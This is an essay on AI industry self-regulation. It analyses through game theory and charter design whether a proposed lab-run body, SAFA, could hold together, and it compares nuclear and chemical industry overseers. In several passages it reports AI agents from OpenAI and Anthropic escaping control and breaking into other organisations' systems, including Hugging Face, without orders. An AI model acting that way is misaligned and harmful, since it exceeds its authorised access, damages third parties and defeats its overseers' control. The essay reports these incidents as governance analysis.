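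This is a minimum-participation clause, which is common in treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia's ratification brought it into effect in 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted. The clause protected countries from acting almost alone, but it also gave Russia considerable bargaining power.

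A high threshold works only if the signatories would give up when they fell short. With ten labs and the same costs and benefits as before, each would gain 7 if all joined. The founders could set the threshold at ten, but if only nine signed, those nine would still gain 6 each by going ahead. The tenth lab will therefore expect them to drop the threshold, which would let it benefit without joining. A threshold of four is more credible, because three labs would only break even by going ahead and might well not bother. Membership may then stop at four, because a fifth lab would gain 2 by joining but 4 by staying out.

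The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can make countries cut pollution, so he looked for agreements that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such an agreement could keep many members only when full cooperation was little better than each country acting alone. When cooperation would bring large gains, countries were also strongly tempted to leave the cuts to others, and few stayed in.

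In Barrett's model, all countries were identical and members got no separate reward, so a body with valuable members-only benefits could do better. AI also has few leading companies. Four of the roughly five frontier labs would cover most of the American frontier, whereas four of 190 countries would hardly affect the climate.

The agreements AI companies have made so far loosely fit Barrett's pattern. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Meta and Musk's company joined the White House accord, which House Speaker Mike Johnson called "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). SAFA, whose planners want it to have more power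 than any of these arrangements provides, has three founders. But this is weak evidence, because SAFA has not settled how companies become members, and some of those outside may not have been invited.

Members can also strengthen a shallow agreement later. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Minimum-participation clauses could help if the founders applied them to particular rules rather than to the whole body. Sharing incident reports imposes little burden, so three labs could begin immediately. A rule that delayed releases by two months could take effect only once Meta and Musk's company had also accepted it. The risk is that the more burdensome rules would never take effect, while the founders took credit for writing them.

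One leading lab has already promised something like this, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner", according to a statement quoted in Lawfare. This could be the beginning of a real agreement, since rivals would at least know what they had to do. But the lab can easily escape its promise until somebody defines who is near the frontier and what counts as verification. If a single Chinese lab counts as near the frontier, its refusal to slow down could release everyone else.

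### When cheating pays

Once labs have joined, they choose again with every new model whether to comply or cheat. This repetition can hold an agreement together, because a lab that cheats on one model may lose its rivals' cooperation on later ones.

Let R be what a lab gets in each period when all members comply. Let T be what it gets when it cheats and the others still comply, for instance by skipping a test and reaching customers first. When the others find out, they stop complying too, and from then on everybody gets P. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a lab cares about the future. With a d of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 today.

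A lab that always complies gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A lab that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP. Solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 10, T = 14 and P = 6, the lab complies if d is at least 4/8, or 0.5. If T rises to 22, d must be at least 12/16, or 0.75.

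If a period is a year, a company that discounts future profits at 10 percent has a d of about 0.91, which easily meets both conditions. But d also has to include the chance that the contest ends. If a lab believes there is a 30 percent chance each year that somebody will gain a decisive lead, after which the agreement no longer matters, its d falls to about 0.64. It would still comply when T is 14, but it would cheat when T is 22. The threat of later retaliation is therefore weaker for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, which is worrying because many of them run frontier labs.

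Secrecy makes the problem worse. If cheating stays hidden for n periods, the cheat collects T in each of them before dropping to P. Compliance then requires

dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the lab with a d of 0.64, two years of secrecy make the left side about 0.41, which is too low even when T is 14. So a lab that would keep an agreement with yearly inspections might break it if inspectors came every two years.

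Labs can be slow to notice even their own failures, as Anthropic was with its break-ins. Vague promises make discovery even slower, because rivals can't tell when a lab has broken one. A lab that promises only "appropriate" care, for example, could release almost anything without clearly breaking its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

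Outside evaluators working inside a lab should shorten the period of secrecy, and Anthropic has agreed to allow them. Amodei calls this the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. By acting first, Anthropic has made any cheating of its own easier to detect, but this doesn't show it what its rivals are doing. Its evaluators would support an agreement much better if Google and OpenAI admitted some too.

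### Whether rivals would really retaliate

President Trump said of the companies that signed the accord, "They're really going to be policing each other". The model assumes that they would punish a cheat by permanently abandoning their own restraint. That would hurt the labs doing the policing as well as the cheat, because each would drop from 10 to 6.

The other labs would be tempted to forgive after a year or two of retaliation. If T is 14 and they resume cooperation after one period, the cheat gains 4 and loses 4 a year later, so any lab that values the present even slightly more than the future comes out ahead by cheating. With two periods of retaliation, a lab complies if d is at least about 0.62. When T is 22, the cheat gains 12 and loses only 4 in each period of retaliation, so even three periods are not enough to deter it.

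Rivals can also mistake an accident for cheating. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from the company. If an agreement had required every other lab to abandon its safety rules in response, an accident at one company would have made every lab more dangerous. Penalties that fall only on the offender, such as forfeited bonds or expulsion, avoid much of this problem.

### A lead that feeds on itself

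AI-driven research may raise T well above its value in an ordinary industry. A carmaker that skips a safety test and launches a month early gains an extra month of sales. A lab that starts using a new model a month early can also use it to help develop the next one.

Suppose two labs each need ten months to develop a new generation of models, and one saves a month by skipping a review. It is then a tenth of a generation ahead. If AI does more and more of the research, the next generation may take five months and the one after that two and a half. The lab's one-month lead would then equal two fifths of a generation. If customers and investors prefer the stronger model, the lead also brings in money for more computing power, which could lengthen the lead.

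The lab could gain most of this by using the unreviewed model internally, without releasing it. A body that tested models only before release would miss the breach labs would be most tempted to commit.

A lasting lead also weakens the punishment. In the model, every lab gets the same P after an agreement breaks down, but a lab that has cheated starts the new race ahead of the others. If T is 22 and the cheating lab gets 9 after the breakdown while the others get 6, the required d rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. A company that discounts at 10 percent and expects the contest to last forever has a d of 0.91, which is slightly too low. If the cheating lab would get 10 or more, cheating is the better choice for it, however patient it is.

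It is hard to say how far this has already happened. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only part of research, and a lab may still have to wait for computing power or experimental results. But each lab acts on what it believes about T, and Amodei believes AI's ability to build its successors is the main reason progress has been much faster since the summer.

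Fear, by contrast, lowers the required d. Labs that think an unrestrained race could end in disaster will put a much lower value on P. If P were −10 and T were 22, the required d would fall to 12/32, or about 0.38. A frightening accident can therefore make an agreement more stable, provided the labs believe the next one could hurt them too.

### What the labs have done so far

Anthropic is the best-known case of a lab withdrawing a safety commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to hold back more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In early 2026 it dropped this promise, saying it no longer made sense to bind itself alone. In July the Future of Life Institute asked it to reverse part of version 3.0 of the policy.

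This is what the four-lab example predicts for a promise that costs the lab 3 and returns only 1. Thomas's claim that competition "left it no choice" seems too strong. Axios reported that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta says it held back its Muse agent for months. Labs can evidently accept some delays even if competitors don't, at least when a product might embarrass them or an accident just has. Blaming competitors is also a flattering explanation for a company that has broken its word. Still, Anthropic had advertised this promise for years and hurt its reputation by dropping it, which suggests that it expected keeping the promise to do more harm.

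A lab can also defect without anyone deciding to betray an agreement, simply because a manager with a launch date shortens the usual checks once. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of models months before the break-in, and that the company did not act on them. Emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without suitable security checks.

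On the other side, people inside the labs say they want collective restraint. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

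Signing required fairly little of the signatories because they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to have a pause later, not to have one now. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the effort was not purely one of staff rebelling against management. The chief executive of Zhao's employer rejects industry-wide coordination, so a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company.

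Employees could nevertheless reduce T, because a lab that cheated on a safety agreement might lose researchers, who are hard to replace. Thomas wrote that several prominent people had resigned over safety by April, but he took their departures as a sign that competitive pressure still outweighed safety concerns. The threat of resignations would deter cheating more if staff said beforehand which breaches would make them leave.

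In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would rather race ahead whether or not its rivals slowed down. Axios calls the labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat, but that covers only the case where rivals keep racing. If the leading labs would prefer to slow down together, they mainly need reliable evidence about one another, and a body that could verify compliance might be enough. The body would also need penalties if each lab would race ahead while the others slowed down. Anthropic's explanation and the conditional promise quoted in Lawfare fit a preference for slowing down together, but a lab that planned to cheat would say the same things.

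### The labs outside

Some important developers, such as xAI and Meta, may never join. This may be because they would get less from an agreement than the founders would, not because they are more reckless.

A slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which suits a lab in first place better than one in fourth that has bought chips and hired researchers to catch up. If the fourth lab gets only 7 from mutual compliance while T is 14 and P is 6, its d must be at least about 0.88 for it to keep complying. The leaders, who get 10, need only 0.5. Founders who want such a lab to join may have to offer it more than they offer one another, or write rules that restrain the largest models first and leave it room to catch up.

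Chinese and open-weight developers reduce the value of restraint for everyone. In the four-lab example, each member's good behaviour was worth 1 to every lab. Suppose it is worth only 0.6, because a developer outside the agreement will soon release a model with the same dangerous abilities. If all four labs join, each now receives 2.4 from the group's good behaviour and gives up 3, so without a members-only benefit they are all worse off than with no agreement. With the members-only benefit of 2.5, a lab still does better by joining than by staying out, but only by 0.1, so a small rise in what members give up would reverse this.

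Outsiders also make members harder to keep. If they take customers while members wait for test results, R might fall from 10 to 8. With T at 14 and P at 6, the required d would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, the same increase as when T rose to 22. The effect could be smaller, because a cheat also has to compete with outsiders, which would probably reduce T and P as well.

Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If American labs are several months ahead, a member that complied with a 30-day review would still be selling the better model. Amodei has a longer delay in mind. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated plan could provide that time without giving up the American lead. That would be hard with only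 American members unless the labs behind them slowed down too. Those labs might slow somewhat, because they can learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from, but it would be rash to rely on this. For this reason, Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments. Nolan reports that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification on both sides.

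Before then, a body of American labs can still prevent accidents inside its members' own systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face, whatever anyone does in China. The argument about outsiders is mainly an objection to rules meant to prevent a capability from existing anywhere.

### How to recognise a stable membership

Signatures and years of membership are poor evidence of stability, because a lab can stay in a body that never requires it to do anything expensive. For example, six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but hiring an auditor costs them almost nothing compared with their revenue. Outsiders will therefore learn little about how these companies would respond to an expensive rule if all six comply, but will learn a lot if one fails to.

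The most convincing evidence that the agreement can hold would be a member that held back a profitable model that was ready for release, because the body told it to, while a rival sold a comparable one. If that lab was still a member a year later and gave inspectors the same access, the agreement would have survived the situation most likely to break it. Observers would also need some reason to think the lab would otherwise have released the model, such as a launch date set before the review.

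A single case could reflect one unusually careful chief executive. The evidence would be more persuasive if labs in weaker positions behaved the same way, and did so when the delay affected internal research as well as sales. SAFA could help show whether they do by publishing, after a suitable interval, when each member submitted a model, what the reviewers required and when the lab began using the model.

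## How founders' interests show in the charter

A founder that expects a rule to delay its releases can break the rule, leave the body, or help write a charter under which the rule never passes. The last option does the founder less harm and attracts less attention. Economists who have studied self-regulators are pessimistic about what founders will write. Some constitutional theorists would be more hopeful, at least about rules the founders adopt early.

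### An SRO left alone, and under threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) examines how strictly a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would police its own members for fraud. In its model, a broker invests money for a client who can't see the returns, so the broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. The client can rely on the threat of an investigation and a fine to keep the broker honest, or can offer a success fee so large that lying is no longer worthwhile.

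Clients would prefer to rely mostly on investigations, which are cheaper than success fees. But the SRO decides how often to investigate, and it wants its members to earn as much as possible, so it investigates rarely. Clients then have to offer large success fees, and brokers who otherwise compete with one another gain much of the power of a monopoly. No broker cheats in this outcome, but the members profit because clients must pay them more to stay honest when enforcement is lax.

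In an earlier version of the model, published as *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), the SRO also sets lower penalties than clients would choose, and may even investigate less when investigations become cheaper. If SAFA's founders controlled how often it tested AI models, better and cheaper tests would not necessarily lead to more testing.

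The result changes if a government can also investigate after seeing how much the SRO investigates. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives an example. The percentages below are the chances that a broker who reports a poor result will be investigated. The first number in each cell is the SRO's payoff and the second is the government's, which reflects what clients gain.

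| SRO's rate | Government: 0% | Government: 32% | Government: 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government never acted, the SRO would choose an investigation rate of 32 percent and earn 17. But the government's best response to that rate is to investigate another 32 percent itself, which leaves the SRO with 10. If the SRO did nothing, the government would investigate 67 percent and the SRO would earn 8. The SRO does best by choosing 67 percent itself, because the government then does not investigate and the SRO earns 11. Its members have no reason to exceed the rate the government would have chosen on its own.

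In this example, an investigation costs the government 40 and the SRO 10. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost to 55, the rate needed to keep the government out fell from 67 to 54 percent. By the same logic, CAISI's shortage of resources could lower the standard SAFA has to meet.

Van Koten and Ortmann also had 168 people in Prague play versions of this game for money. By the last few of ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. The players acting as the SRO made most of the mistakes, since they had to foresee the government's reply. But all the players could see the payoffs, and those acting as the government faced no lobbyists or elections. The experiment therefore supports the model's logic better than it supports the idea that real governments make credible threats.

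### Which assumptions hold for AI

A board of lab executives would plausibly favor the labs, although a board with an independent majority might not. The government would probably have to pay more than insiders to learn the same things about an AI model. However, an investigation in the economic model always uncovers the truth, and nobody can yet promise that a test for deception will do so, no matter how much the investigator spends.

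The victims are also different. Brokers' clients can take their money elsewhere, and the 2000 version of the economic model predicts stricter enforcement when clients have better alternatives. People killed by a biological weapon that an AI model helped someone make may never have been the lab's customers, so an AI body has less reason to be strict than a self-regulatory organization for brokers. But one lab's accident also harms the other labs, which gives members a reason to police one another, and the economic model leaves this out.

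The most doubtful assumption is that government officials can see how much the SRO enforces and that the SRO believes they will step in if it does too little. SAFA could keep its inspections confidential. In September the White House had told the labs to agree among themselves first, so the founders had little to pre-empt. The freeze on Anthropic's models in June was a real threat, but no lab could tell how much testing would have prevented it. The bills in Congress may eventually pose a clearer threat. Even then, under the model, SAFA would do just enough to stop them from passing.

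The model also adds all the members' profits together, so it leaves out the case where a founder supports a strict rule because it raises rivals' costs.

Lenient oversight can be worse than none. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an SRO's investigations can crowd out the penalties customers impose through a firm's reputation, leaving customers worse off. Something similar could happen in AI if buyers and journalists stopped asking hard questions about a model once SAFA had approved it.

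### Binding a lab before it knows what a rule will cost

There is a good argument for making founders accept strict rules on the first day. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (republished in 2000), distinguish choosing a rule from making a decision under it. People who choose a lasting rule can't be sure how it will affect them, so they can agree on more. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on the book, leaves open whether they could agree unanimously.

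The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own characteristics. Buchanan relied instead on people's real uncertainty about the future, as Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains. His standard example was liability for accidents, according to Econlib. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause the next accident or be hurt in it, so nearly everyone can accept a fair rule.

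The founders of SAFA are in much the same position with escaped agents. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, no founder knows whose agents will be next or whose servers they will attack. This would be a good time to agree on a strict duty to report incidents, before one of the three has an embarrassing incident it wants to hide.

But on many other rules, the leading labs know their position well. Each knows its revenue, its computing power and roughly when its next model will be ready. The lab with the best model knows that a general slowdown would help preserve its lead. Buchanan expected people to use everything they know when choosing a rule, so his argument gives no reason to expect impartiality here.

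The founders' uncertainty about which of them a rule will favour protects them mainly from one another. Google may not know whether a confidentiality rule will help it more than OpenAI, but all three labs know they will be inspected. They could unanimously agree, on terms fair to all three, to keep bad test results from the public. Outsiders therefore need a part in writing the charter despite the founders' uncertainty.

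Founders can sometimes restrain self-interest by deliberately leaving decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls a rule that does this a "veil rule" (The Yale Law Journal, 2001). SAFA's board could fix the pass mark for a new test before any lab has run its model on it. It could also adopt a rule that takes effect in three years, when another lab may be ahead. Vermeule notes that over a long enough period, people may be unable to tell whose interests they would be favouring. Fixing the pass mark early has almost no downside, but a three-year wait could leave the most dangerous models uncovered.

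### Who counts as a frontier lab

A founder would like a definition of covered models that includes its rivals' models and lets it predict which of its own planned releases will be covered. A strict overseer needs a definition based on dangerous abilities, so that labs can't escape oversight by keeping a model for internal use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* offers a partial compromise by counting a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This threshold rises automatically, so nobody has to vote to raise it and small developers are less likely to cross it by accident. But a model can fall below it and still be as dangerous as before. An oversight body would need to add a fixed threshold for each serious danger, with cheaper tests for models that are no longer new.

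The Frontier Model Forum also has admission criteria. According to a 2024 version of its *Membership* page, a company had to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a deployment. This requirement makes sense for a group that shares research, but an oversight body with the same rule would turn away the careless labs it most needed to inspect. Its charter could instead let any frontier lab submit to inspection and make good safety practice a condition of passing.

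### Seats and votes

In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders took on the job of arranging its charter, governance and funding. They also promised an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still described this board as a future plan. By September 2026, the same page described only an operating board of representatives from member companies. Companies hold the votes, though the Forum may have advisers it does not list there.

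SAFA's founders would find it hard to defend a board like that. Suppose they instead create nine seats, keep three and give six to independent members. Who controls the board then depends on how many votes it takes to pass a rule.

| Votes needed | Can the six independents act alone? | Independents the founders need to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | Yes, with one to spare | 2 |
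| 6 (two-thirds) | Yes, if all six agree | 1 |
| 7 (three-quarters) | No | 0 |

Under the three-quarters rule, the founders can block any proposal by voting together, although they have only a third of the seats. They could still describe the board as having a large independent majority. A two-thirds rule removes this veto, but all six independents must then vote together to pass a rule the founders oppose. If each independent has a 10 percent chance of siding with the founders on a given rule, and they decide separately, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will do so and the rule will fail. Under a simple majority, the founders need two allies to block a rule, and the chance falls to 11 percent. If the founders had chosen all six independents from the same circle, these chances could be much higher.

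An empty independent seat can also restore the founders' veto. With five independents and three founders, a two-thirds majority still takes six votes, whether it is counted from all nine seats or only the eight filled ones. If the founders can delay the appointment of a new independent, they can block every rule in the meantime. Giving a fourth lab its own seat would have the same effect, because two-thirds of a ten-seat board is seven votes and there are only six independents. The charter can prevent both problems by giving the labs three seats in total, however many join, and by letting the remaining independents fill a vacancy.

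Founders have one good reason to want a veto. Without it, two labs and four independents could vote to delay the third lab's release, and the two labs would profit. Keeping labs out of decisions about particular models solves this problem better than a veto. The labs could vote on general rules, while the independents alone decided whether a model had passed.

These voting rules matter little if the founders can replace the board. Some nonprofits have legal members who elect and remove the directors, while others have boards that fill their own seats. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were SAFA's only legal members and had that power, a two-thirds rule would protect the independent directors only until the next election.

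### Money and staff

A founder would prefer to decide each year how much to pay, because it could then pay less after a harsh report. An overseer needs funding that doesn't depend on its findings. American accountants once cut off funding for an inquiry by the board that oversaw them. The Forum has modest protection against this, because its 2024 membership criteria required companies to support its safety work financially for at least three years.

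A reserve makes such a commitment more useful. If SAFA cost $90 million a year and three founders split the bill equally, each would pay $30 million. With one year's spending in reserve, which is FINRA's own target, SAFA could replace one founder's payments for three years. If all three stopped paying, it would have only one year to find other money.

Labs would like to temporarily lend their own engineers to the body. The body would gain skills it could not easily hire, but an engineer who expects to return to a lab may hesitate to fail that lab's model. The usual remedy is to keep people off cases that involve their own employer. With only three founders, though, a Google engineer would then be judging a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to a competitor's secrets and a reason to be harsh.

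It would be safer to let staff seconded from labs build tests and equipment but not judge any member's model. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want labs to lend engineers for shared equipment, as part of their plan to separate the rules from the testing. Permanent staff could judge the models, with a waiting period before they could work at a lab. The wait would make recruitment harder, so the body might have to pay people during it.

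### Results, amendments and exit

A lab would like to own the results of its tests and decide who sees them. If it has that control, an overseer can find a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone. The charter could give the lab a short period to fix the problem and remove trade secrets from the findings before the body may publish them. Instructions for exploiting a weakness should stay secret for longer. The body also needs the right to tell the government about an urgent danger immediately, and to keep its records if the lab leaves.

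A founder would like every amendment to need its consent, but an overseer needs to replace a test quickly when labs learn how to pass it. Many organisations handle this by keeping the basic terms hard to change and leaving technical details to staff. Nguyen and colleagues would also write into the charter a duty to revise the methods regularly, so that a founder could argue about the content of a revision but not about whether to have one.

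The Frontier Model Forum's method for rating jailbreaks, published in November 2026, shows how a lab-run body amends its work. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and the method combines scores for what a jailbreak makes possible and how easily people can find and use it. Anyone may comment until 21 December, but the Forum will then review the comments "in consultation with our members", according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. That is harmless enough for a voluntary rating scale, but it would be a serious weakness if the same process decided which jailbreaks were bad enough to delay a member's model.

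The charter's other clauses bind a lab only while it is a member, so their effect depends on the terms of exit. If a lab can leave with 30 days' notice, it can wait for a bad result, resign and release the model a month later. With a year's notice, a lab that releases four major models a year would have to submit about four more for review before it could leave. Founders will reasonably worry about being stuck in a body that their rivals have taken over. The charter could allow a faster exit if the board broke its own procedures, with an outside arbitrator deciding whether it had. A lab that only disliked a result would still have to serve the full notice period.

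### What SAFA's founders have made public

SAFA had no public charter in early December. Hassabis's July proposal and the September reports about SAFA leave most of these clauses open.

| Clause | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above benchmark thresholds the body sets | Much the same, but Meta and many open-source developers are not expected in the first round |
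| Seats and votes | Board to include independent experts and open-source representatives, no voting rule | Not reported |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Staff | No rules on secondment or conflicts of interest | Candidates for senior posts, but no rules on secondment |
| Test results | Ownership not specified | Rules for reporting incidents planned, ownership of results not reported |
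| Amendment | Tests revised about quarterly, nothing on the charter | Not reported |
| Exit | Nothing | Not reported, and rules for joining undecided |

The companies may have private drafts that answer these questions, so the gaps are not proof that they want a weak body. Defining a frontier lab is also less urgent than settling the rules on vetoes and exit. SAFA could start with an imperfect definition and improve it later if the voting rule allowed. A founders' veto or an easy exit would be much harder to remove, because the founders would have to agree to give it up.

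Another concern is that the founders seem to be choosing a chief executive before a board. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the job, but nobody has reported who will sit on the board. The first chief executive will probably hire the first staff and may suggest independent board members. If the founders choose that person alone, they will influence SAFA for years, even under a good voting rule. They could limit this influence by appointing someone for six months and letting the independent board members decide whether that person stays.

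### Charters that tighten over time

Founders who refuse strict terms at the outset may accept them if they take effect later, because the burden is more distant and they are less sure who will bear it. Hassabis wrote that his framework "could be ratcheted up if the seriousness of the situation demands", but he did not say who would decide this. A charter can schedule some of the tightening so that it doesn't require another vote.

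The simplest device is for founders to lose seats on fixed dates. Suppose founders start with three seats on the nine-seat board with a three-quarters rule, which gives them a joint veto. If one of those seats passes to an independent after a year, the seven independents can pass a rule without the founders if they all agree. If a second passes after two years, the remaining founder needs two independents to block a rule. The founders would then have a veto while the body is new and its staff untested, when they have most reason to fear a foolish decision.

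The charter must make the transfer automatic. If the transfer requires a board vote, the founders can block it and keep their veto. The three founders would need four independents to vote with them if the charter instead let the transfer go ahead unless seven members voted to stop it.

Funding can also grow without a vote by the labs if fees are a share of revenue. A fee of 0.05 percent would bring in $10 million a year from a lab with $20 billion in revenue, and $32.5 million if the lab grew to $65 billion. The body would then have more money as its members became more powerful. But these fees also give the body an interest in its members' success, so it should keep any surplus in reserve instead of paying bonuses from it.

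A third device makes rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The nine-seat board could require five votes to make a test stricter and seven to loosen it. The six independent members could then tighten a rule on their own, but the founders would need four of their votes to loosen one.

Some strict rules will turn out to be mistakes, and requiring seven votes to weaken them makes those mistakes hard to correct. A test that wrongly fails safe models would stay in force as long as three members defended it. Founders who foresee this may also refuse to approve any rule they are not completely sure about. It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes the rules stricter or weaker, for example when a new test is stricter about cyberattacks and more lenient about biology. The board could reduce these problems by having every test expire on a set date unless five members renew it. But a majority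 of five could then let a good test lapse, even though weakening it would have taken seven votes. A safer version would keep the old test in force until the board had approved a replacement.

None of these devices can stop the founders from leaving together and starting a less demanding body, but a charter can make that harder. If the test equipment, the records and the reserve all belonged to SAFA, the founders would have to build a new body without them and explain to the public why they had left.

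## What happened when other industries founded their own overseers

A strict charter can still fail when a powerful member refuses to comply. Since the 1930s, four American industries have founded their own overseers, and each overseer eventually faced such members. The nuclear power industry handled them best, and the accounting industry probably handled them worst.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's other reactors realised that another accident, at anyone's plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running a plant and to inspect its members. Its founding chairman said that each company with a reactor licence had become "a hostage of each other licensee".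 *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study based on well over a hundred interviews, describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

INPO had no legal power over its members. It sent teams, which included experienced staff on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each nuclear plant. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president showed them to the chief executives of all the companies at a closed meeting. The chief executive responsible for the worst plant therefore had to face the people whose business it was endangering.

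Poor performance also cost companies money. They had set up a mutual insurer that covered only INPO members and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. Thomas notes, however, that the industry founded INPO after both insurers and direct regulation had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident.

Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised it, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early in 1988 INPO's president told the company's leaders that senior management was at fault and that their recovery plan did not address this. Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and its president both left soon afterwards.

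INPO deserves some credit for this, because a government regulator can usually close a plant more easily than it can change who runs the company. But the executives could ignore INPO, a private body, as long as the reactors were running. INPO became much more persuasive once a public regulator had shut the reactors down.

INPO seldom turned directly to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* mentions only two occasions when INPO chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, one of which ended in a shutdown order. Members knew INPO could do so again.

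American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. Every company with a reactor had joined INPO, so there were no outsiders to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms tend to join at the same time. Researchers would have the same difficulty if every frontier lab joined SAFA in its first year.

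### Chemicals

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

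Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. But the codes did not specify how much a company had to achieve. King and Lenox observe that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production process, or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to check it. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

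To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox used the reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its line of business and number of employees, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

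When Responsible Care began in 1990, its members were on average larger, better known and dirtier than other firms, even after allowing for the kind of chemicals they made. Over the following years they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's improvement accelerated after 1990 mostly because of firms outside the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at the total might have thought the programme was working well.

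King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement down. When they compared each firm only with its own earlier record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

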